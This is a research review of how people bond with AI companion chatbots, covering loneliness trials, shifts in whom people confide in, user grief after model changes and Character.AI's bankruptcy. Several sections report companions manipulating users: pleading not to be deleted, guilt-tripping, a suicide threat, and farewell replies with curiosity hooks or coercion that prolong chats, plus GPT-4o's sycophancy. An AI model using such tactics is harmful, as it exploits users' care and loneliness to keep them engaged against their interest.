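Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that attachment in a healthy relationship deepens as the relationship matures and delivers benefits, and that this didn't happen in the trial. Participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. The warm versions also didn't improve wellbeing.

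This answers the comparison with a happy marriage well, but it works less well against more ordinary bonds. For example, people can be sad when a colleague leaves even if they have grown tired of that colleague's stories. People also felt considerably better understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones on average, even though the feeling declined. Sadness rose with the cold versions too, which suggests that some of it came from losing a daily routine.

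A fairer test would include a group who talked to a friendly human stranger for ten minutes a day. If their sadness also grew and their sense of being understood also fell, the pattern would be little evidence of an effect specific to AI. Until someone runs that comparison, the trial is good evidence that liking and wanting can separate within a month of chatbot use, but weaker evidence that the separation is unhealthy.

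### Whom people confide in next

A chatbot can also change a person's habits without any strong bond. In the main trial, talking to a warm version raised people's self-reported likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100, and having emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such changes more directly in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by looking at whom people would choose to confide in next.

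In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human listener, regardless of preference, and told the person which it was. The pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human listeners received the same instructions as the AI to be supportive.

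About two-thirds of participants chose the AI. They expected a stranger to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental. People rated the AI above the human listener only if they had chosen an AI. An automated check found that the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably came from how people received them.

Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices. The effect appeared whether people had first wanted an AI or a human.

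In the paper's headcounts, talking to a human listener appears to have changed people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot did. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, 67.7% had already chosen one beforehand, and that share rose by only 2.4 points. Of the 415 who talked to a human, the share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. They also found their listener much less judgemental than they had expected. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the question changed slightly and no group went without a conversation, but a short, kind exchange with a stranger may weaken a preference for AI.

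The paper's fourth study lasted 28 days and used data from the 981-person trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tracked loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

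| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for a chatbot rose in the personal and open-ended groups, and both differed clearly from the non-personal group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in preference for a human than the non-personal group. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people said they would choose a human than a chatbot. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom the participants turned to in a real crisis.

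The same research team has given two accounts of what caused the shift. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that people often drift into emotional support while using a chatbot for something else. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and finds the reply comforting. The article attributes the preference shift to "routine AI conversation". The team's August paper, which reports the experiments, says more specifically that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal.

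The August version fits the data better. People in the non-personal group also had a routine conversation every day, but their preferences hardly changed. The June article reports this result too, although it is hard to reconcile with the article's broader claim. The open-ended group, however, supports part of the June argument. Nobody told these participants to discuss their feelings, and software classed only 9.6% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Their preference for a chatbot still rose by 9.5 points. Ordinary use can apparently change whom people want to confide in, provided that personal matters can come up.

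ChatGPT's replies may matter too. Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer a chatbot at the end, even after Shi and colleagues accounted for their preference at the start. This is a correlation, and people who were warming to the chatbot may have confided more and so received more validation.

### Features that keep people talking

In these trials, the researchers decided when and how long people talked. Companion apps can encourage more use, and their makers often earn more from it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day, and tracked the "relationship" through levels that unlocked features such as greater intimacy. All five apps nudged users to return regularly,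 for instance with unprompted notifications or expressions of worry after an absence. When the researchers told Nomi's character that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, it asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply.

That was a single message to a new account, so it doesn't show how often Nomi replies this way. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include examples from longer relationships. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He stopped talking about his studies and asked what was worrying it. A woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she said yes. These replies appeal to the urge to give care that De Freitas described. Shen and colleagues warn that a chatbot that simulates having a stake in a relationship can exploit users'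 guilt.

Chen and Hiniker call these features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that use people's impulse to look after relationships for the product's benefit. Evidence from sixteen volunteers can show that such replies occur, but not that a company planned them. In the most disturbing case, a companion threatened suicide when a young woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had created that companion, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The company may still be responsible for what its app allows, but that is different from writing the threat itself.

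General-purpose assistants can produce milder versions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, includes a checklist of "engagement hooks", such as hinting at information that the assistant could give at once or remarking on how long the user has been away. The checklist also includes "I'm always here for you", unless the user asked for a companion. The phrase is kind, but one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that her companion began to seem more like a person than a tool when it told her something similar, "you have me".

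The best evidence on whether such tactics work concerns the moment when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examines how six companion apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would be hurt, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently avoid them.

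The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative one in reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective was a curiosity hook, in which Jessie said it had one more thing to say before they left. People sent an average of about 3.5 more messages after the hook, compared with about 0.25 after a neutral goodbye, which is where the paper gets its headline figure of up to 14 times as many messages. The difference in time was smaller, at about 98 seconds compared with 16.

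De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and that anger led people to write more after the pushier replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This differs from the slow growth of attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although in both cases people continued with something they didn't particularly enjoy. Guilt may well matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but an experiment with people who have only just met the companion can't test that.

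A last experiment suggests that user complaints won't be enough to end the practice. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how they would respond to an app that used it. Needy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. The curiosity hook had no such effect compared with a neutral goodbye, although people recognised it as more manipulative. Because the hook also prolongs conversations the most, a company that wanted longer conversations would have little commercial reason to give it up.

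## Does relying on a chatbot leave people better or worse off?

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. But in randomised trials lasting two or three weeks, it reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence diary or playing word games. Heavy users are lonelier on average than light users, and two surveys, each lasting a year, suggest that chatbot use may make people slightly lonelier. Neither survey shows that chatbot use is the cause, largely because lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot.

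### How a harmless chatbot can look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 300 are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, and the other 700 score 30. A new chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness, but 40% of the lonely adults become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. That difference is plausible, since PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes students who were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood.

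| | Lonely people | Other people | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 70 | 48.9 |
| Everyone else | 180 | 630 | 36.7 |

A survey of these people would find heavy users 12 points lonelier than everyone else, even though the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. If it had made every heavy user 5 points less lonely, they would still average 43.9, about 7 points above everyone else, and the chatbot would wrongly appear to have made them lonelier.

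Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, each group of 500 will contain about 150 lonely people and start with an average score of about 39. Any sizeable gap that appears later is probably due to the chatbot.

Surveying the same people over time partly separates the effect of chatbot use from that of earlier loneliness, because researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start. But suppose two equally lonely men answer the first survey, and one of them then loses his job. He becomes lonelier and starts talking to a chatbot every night. By the second survey, his loneliness and chatbot use have both risen, but the chatbot may have caused none of the increase in loneliness.

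### Fifteen minutes of company

The best evidence of relief comes from an experiment that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran in April 2023. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and measured their loneliness before and after. The main results were:

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
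|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot lowered loneliness by about 7 points, as did talking to a human stranger. Loneliness fell slightly among YouTube viewers, but the change was not statistically significant, and people left alone with their thoughts became lonelier. Participants had expected the chatbot to help less than it did.

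The claim that a chatbot works as well as a person is uncertain because, with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. The human partners were also other paid participants rather than friends. The main analysis excluded more than half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question, though the results held when De Freitas and colleagues included them. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, so current models might do better.

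In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week, and it reduced loneliness throughout. That relief is useful on a bad evening, but a person can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

### Several weeks of daily conversation

The clearest test of whether chatbots bring lasting relief compared one with a real person. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial, which the university's researchers ran with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling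 did, but it was no better at reducing loneliness.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those from the human partners, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students did show more empathy towards a person than towards Sam.

Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend or suggest going to a party. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students paired with a person swapped contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. The trial therefore compared Sam with a potential friend on the same campus, which is a harder standard than an anonymous stranger. Few of the students were severely lonely, and all had plenty of other people nearby.

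*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect of up to nearly half a standard deviation, so it rules out only fairly large benefits and harms.

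Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the people playing word games. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano measured this desire with statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now". A higher score could mean that Replika had encouraged people to socialise, or that it had left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

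People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they did not tend to score higher on social health. Among people who played word games, those who saw the games as more humanlike also tended to report larger social effects, although this link was weaker. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from how some people answer questionnaires.

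Chatbots seem to produce emotional bonds more easily than changes in wellbeing. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people asked to use an assistant for social and emotional conversations for five weeks with 60 who used AI as usual. The first group's self-reported attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points. Ordinary use probably produces a smaller increase, because one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the assistant.

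### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The randomised part of the trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did not find that chatbots make people lonely, although the trial is the one most often cited as evidence that they do. The same trial supplied Shi and colleagues' 28-day data. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each of the 981 participants both a type of conversation and a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice). They then measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

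Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. About 327 people used each mode, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but the trial could have missed smaller ones. In Kirk and colleagues' larger trial, making a chatbot warmer also had no discernible effect on wellbeing.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. Its null result means only that talking to ChatGPT about feelings, or hearing it speak in an engaging voice, was not measurably worse than the alternatives.

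Participants who chose to talk to ChatGPT more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use beyond a daily minimum. Someone may have talked to ChatGPT for longer because they were having a miserable month, like the lonely people in the invented example.

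*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result from the same trial. People who used voice had better emotional wellbeing once the analysis adjusted for how long each person had talked. But adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can bring back the differences that random assignment removed. If speaking is quicker and more pleasant than typing, for example, an hour a day of voice chat may be normal, while only a very lonely person types for that long. Comparing the two would make voice look beneficial even if it had no effect, so the unadjusted null result is more trustworthy.

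Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside a trial. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or requests for support, so no one read the conversations themselves. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

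Most people used ChatGPT for fairly neutral or practical purposes, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. A trial that averages across 981 people could easily miss an effect confined to so few. However, among the 4,076 people who answered a survey, power users differed from other users less than their usage might suggest. They were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

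Data on ordinary use can also mislead about whether voice makes people emotionally dependent. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, they detected no difference in dependence. Yet in a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. This may be because people prefer to speak when they want to talk about their feelings.

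### A year of ordinary use

No published trial has lasted long enough to show what a year of heavy use does, so the longest-running evidence comes from surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Each time, they asked how emotionally isolated people felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, including for companionship and for advice on life decisions.

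People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and increased chatbot use also tended to precede increased isolation. If both links are causal, some people could turn to a chatbot because they feel alone, feel more alone as a result, and then use it even more.

The order of events makes this better evidence than a single survey, since isolation that appears in August can't have caused chatbot use in April. The order doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a depression that sets in slowly and affects chatbot use first. Folk and Dunn did find that major events such as moving house or a breakup did not predict greater chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the results still depend on self-reports. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 answered all four surveys.

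The bigger problem is that Folk and Dunn found the second half of the cycle on only one of two measures. Chatbot use predicted isolation when they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation for this, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation more than a person's settled view of their social life. That is plausible, but a single question also picks up more random variation, and the analysis was exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

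### Less time with other people?

The main theory of how chatbots could cause loneliness is social displacement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested it with existing users of Character.AI. They surveyed 1,182 American adults and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

The researchers examined how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. Intensity included hours of use, how many chatbots people felt comfortable confiding in, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and intensive users were more likely to use chatbots for companionship a year later.

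Zhang and colleagues then traced a path from engagement to wellbeing. At the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. To estimate how much of the link ran through time with people, the researchers multiplied the two steps together. For intensity, the calculation is roughly:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

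Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Together, these figures imply a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing, or at most about 0.04 points on the study's seven-point scale, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life. The researchers also estimated how much early engagement predicted lower wellbeing through continued engagement, and those effects were similarly small, at −0.02 to −0.03.

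Even this small effect may not mean that chatbot use replaced time with people. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the drop in wellbeing could have come first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then spend evenings with a chatbot. The researchers also measured time with people only once, so they can't show that it fell for anyone. Chatbot use at the start of the year, the only measure of use that clearly came first, did not directly predict wellbeing at the end.

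Zhang and colleagues tried to account for timing by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys, using blends of each person's first and second answers. Greater use still went with lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as the first answers were given more weight. Because the simulation included no new observations from between the surveys, it can't show which change came first.

Nearly 63% of participants dropped out, which adds to the uncertainty. Most of them had stopped using the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, but it can't fully make up for the missing data. For instance, if the happiest heavy users left, the remaining ones would make heavy use look worse than it is.

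People were already speaking to each other less before today's chatbots existed. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague estimated that the average number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 every year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Chatbots may add to this decline, but a fall in conversation since 2022 would not by itself be evidence that they had.

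Displacement could still matter for some people, even if the averages don't show it. In the data from the OpenAI and MIT trial, Shi and colleagues found that a month of personal conversations with a chatbot made people less likely to name a human as someone they would confide in. That change in preference could eventually change their behaviour, and friends who heard less from them would also lose something, which surveys of users don't measure.

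### Who gains and who loses?

An average near zero may combine benefits for some people with harm to others. In an earlier paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, much the same team as Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI at a single point in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. According to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, the link between companionship and low wellbeing was strongest among people who mainly used chatbots for companionship.

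People who confided more in chatbots also tended to report lower wellbeing. This may be because a chatbot can't genuinely confide in return, which is part of how confiding usually brings friends closer. But people with more troubles also have more to confide, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other evidence suggests that lonely people may benefit most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions tended to have higher wellbeing, especially if they were very lonely. The two results may be compatible. Modest use could help a lonely person with nobody else to talk to, while a heavy user with few friends could still be worse off than a light user with many. However, the Japanese result is also a correlation, and lonely people who try a new app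 may be more hopeful or energetic than those who don't.

Sahandi and Banks (2026) found in *Self-Expansion Through AI* that feeling close to a chatbot is largely separate from being less lonely. They sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, ranging from people who treated it mainly as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more connected and cared for people felt, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups.

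Some of the most favourable evidence comes from users. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app reviews and found that 19.5% of Replika's mentioned loneliness. Of those, 89.2% were positive, compared with 64.1% of its other reviews. One reviewer, who had just been through a breakup and had no one else to talk to, found the conversations calming. The reviews show that many lonely people value companion apps, but not how often the apps help, because people who gave up on one after a day are probably less likely to write a review.

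Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a less encouraging study of Reddit posts. Replika users wrote more about relationships than similar groups did, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The university presents this as causal evidence because the study used comparison groups to imitate an experiment. But those groups can't fully account for why people start using a companion. Many of the 18 users the researchers interviewed had started during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a breakup, when their posts would probably have become darker anyway.

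Kirk and colleagues list a reduction in suicidal thoughts among the benefits reported by earlier research, and some students who used Replika credited it with reducing theirs. These accounts have no comparison group, and they can't include anyone who died. Still, a person who says that a conversation helped them through a dangerous night may be right, and that benefit would far outweigh a change of 0.02 standard deviations in someone else's wellbeing. A trial of a few hundred mostly healthy volunteers is too small to show whether chatbots occasionally prevent suicides or contribute to them.

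Much therefore depends on what a person would do without the chatbot. A first-year student might talk to a classmate instead, which the UBC trial suggests is better, but a housebound widow might have nobody to talk to. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to a chatbot became less lonely, while those who spent 15 minutes doing nothing became lonelier. Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, accepts that AI companions could be valuable for isolated older people, but warns that nobody yet knows whether they help or harm the severely lonely.

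A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. In another study that Dunn worked on, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation in real life. They seemed to benefit mainly from working out how to begin.

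## What happens when the chatbot changes or disappears?

When a company abruptly changes or withdraws a chatbot, some users grieve much as people do after a breakup. Their reaction is good evidence that they were attached, but it is little help in estimating how common such attachment is, because the people who protest tend to be those who cared most.

Surveys can make chatbots look harmful because lonely people use them more. These episodes avoid that problem because a company usually changes its product for everyone at once, so an individual user's troubles can't explain the timing. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment, and compare what people wrote before and after it.

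### Replika's update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, from the app worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users spoke of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and did not know why the company had made the change or how long it would last. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

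De Freitas's team later compared this episode with ChatGPT's switch to a new model, GPT-5, in August 2025 (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard Gazette). The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post's tone and main emotion, and looked for explicit expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

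Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of all posts on the Replika forums, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Of the posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and about 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though such words don't amount to a diagnosis.

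A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a gloomy February, or a general dislike of updates, for a reaction to this update. The team's 2024 paper, which covers Replika alone, checks for both. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022. It fell by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023. Subtracting each of these changes from the first leaves the part that neither the season nor updates in general can explain:

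11 − (−1) = 12 points, compared with the previous year

11 − (−4) = 15 points, compared with the other update

### Is it still the same companion?

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to what they call identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by deep traits such as morality and personality. Relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases, for example, find changes in character more disruptive than memory loss. Users of AI companions seem to judge similarly. In one of the team's experiments, users saw a companion that turned cold as more changed than one that lost its facial expressions.

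To test whether such a change causes grief, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. They randomly assigned each person to imagine a companion that stayed the same or one that lost interest in deep conversation and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. The table gives the average mourning score out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
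|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The cold companion raised mourning by about 42 points, and the option to go back reduced it by about 12. But when the companion had not changed, the same option nearly doubled mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

An update can feel like a loss even when it improves the companion. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 13.9 when the companion stayed the same, 21.4 when it became better at understanding language, and 40.0 when its new abilities let it talk to thousands of other people and be in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both updates made the app more capable. But all of these scores are predictions about imaginary events, and a story about being rejected is likely to make people report sadness.

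### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o was popular for its warmth but also sycophantic. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026, the company announced that in February it would end API access, which lets other software use the model. Users campaigned to save GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o.

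Many of them wrote about the model as a particular individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes a user whose ChatGPT companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." That user still had the app but felt that Rui depended on the old model. Another user said that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression.

Other users had more practical complaints. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English after the August switch. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost bond, while an English-speaking user found that the new model reasoned less well and tended to contradict itself. Both wanted the old model back, so a count of protesters would include both people grieving a relationship and people who thought the old model worked better.

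The largest analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI together made up 30% of the posts, the campaign itself 11%, and users' rights and AI governance 10%. Users also discussed how much notice they had received, how quickly the model was being withdrawn and whether its replacement was ready. The movement was therefore partly a consumer dispute, so its size is a poor measure of how much users were grieving.

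Protesters commonly described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tests that complaint across generations of the model and rejects it in its title. If that is right, users may have missed GPT-4o's familiar manner more than any real empathy in its replies.

The reaction on the ChatGPT forums was milder than on the Replika forums, with negative posts rising by 13 percentage points compared with 25. Boles attributes the difference to people having chosen Replika for intimate relationships. The comparison doesn't establish that advance notice reduces distress. Replika removed its feature without warning, while OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, but advertising a new model doesn't warn people that they will lose the old one.

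### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI has cut off some users deliberately, and its bankruptcy could have cut off the rest. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was banning minors from its chatbots amid pressure from regulators. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

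*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's notice to users, said the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. The notice linked to sources of support, explained how to export or delete personal data, and said the company intended to warn subscribers before any change affecting paid features.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

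The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over children's privacy. They said there were more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. They had good reason to object, since many of the conversations were intimate and an investment firm was backing the bidder. But the exclusion could also mean that teenagers whom the company had already barred from chatting would lose their saved conversations, which were what remained of the relationship.

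*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* lists bankruptcy, legal trouble, a broken device and an unaffordable subscription among the ordinary ways to lose a chatbot. So a user can lose a companion even if the company never decides to change it.

### How strong is the evidence of grief?

The posts about Replika came from a tiny share of its users. In January and February 2023, 3,784 people wrote the posts that De Freitas and colleagues analysed in their 2024 paper. The paper puts Replika's active users at 2.5 million:

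3,784 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.15%

Users who didn't mind the update had little reason to write about it. Posts per day rose from 93 to 374 afterwards, so part of the rise in negativity may have come from upset people posting more, rather than from the usual posters becoming sadder. De Freitas told the Gazette that he expects Reddit users to react more extremely than the average person, though he thinks the design of the apps also contributes.

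The software that classified the posts made mistakes too. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the user's Replika. Posts containing mental health terms rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The number was still small compared with the 321 posts after the update that contained the word "refund". The later figure of 20% is higher because it covers only posts that already expressed attachment-related loss.

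Money and habit could explain some of this, since people also get upset when a favourite game closes or a television series ends. But in a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, which suggests that the bond itself matters. However, Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit the respondents through the company's official forums, so they were probably unusually loyal.

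Kirk and colleagues' randomized trial supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale, since warmer chatbots caused more separation distress. Neither study compared how people react to actually losing different services. Researchers could do this by applying the same analysis to posts by players of an online game before and after it shut down. If those players wrote about loss and depression as often as Replika's users did, there would be less reason to think AI companions are special.

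Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, reviewed 14 studies and concluded that the distress people feel when a chatbot changes or disappears resembles that of a breakup. The review can't show how often an update causes such distress, because it included only studies of emotional dependence or grief. It is more useful for explaining why the loss can be hard to get over. One reason is ambiguous loss, in which someone is gone in one sense and present in another, like a companion that keeps its name and face but not its personality. Another is disenfranchised grief, which other people don't recognise as legitimate, as when friends laugh at someone for mourning a chatbot.

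### Replacing a model that people depend on

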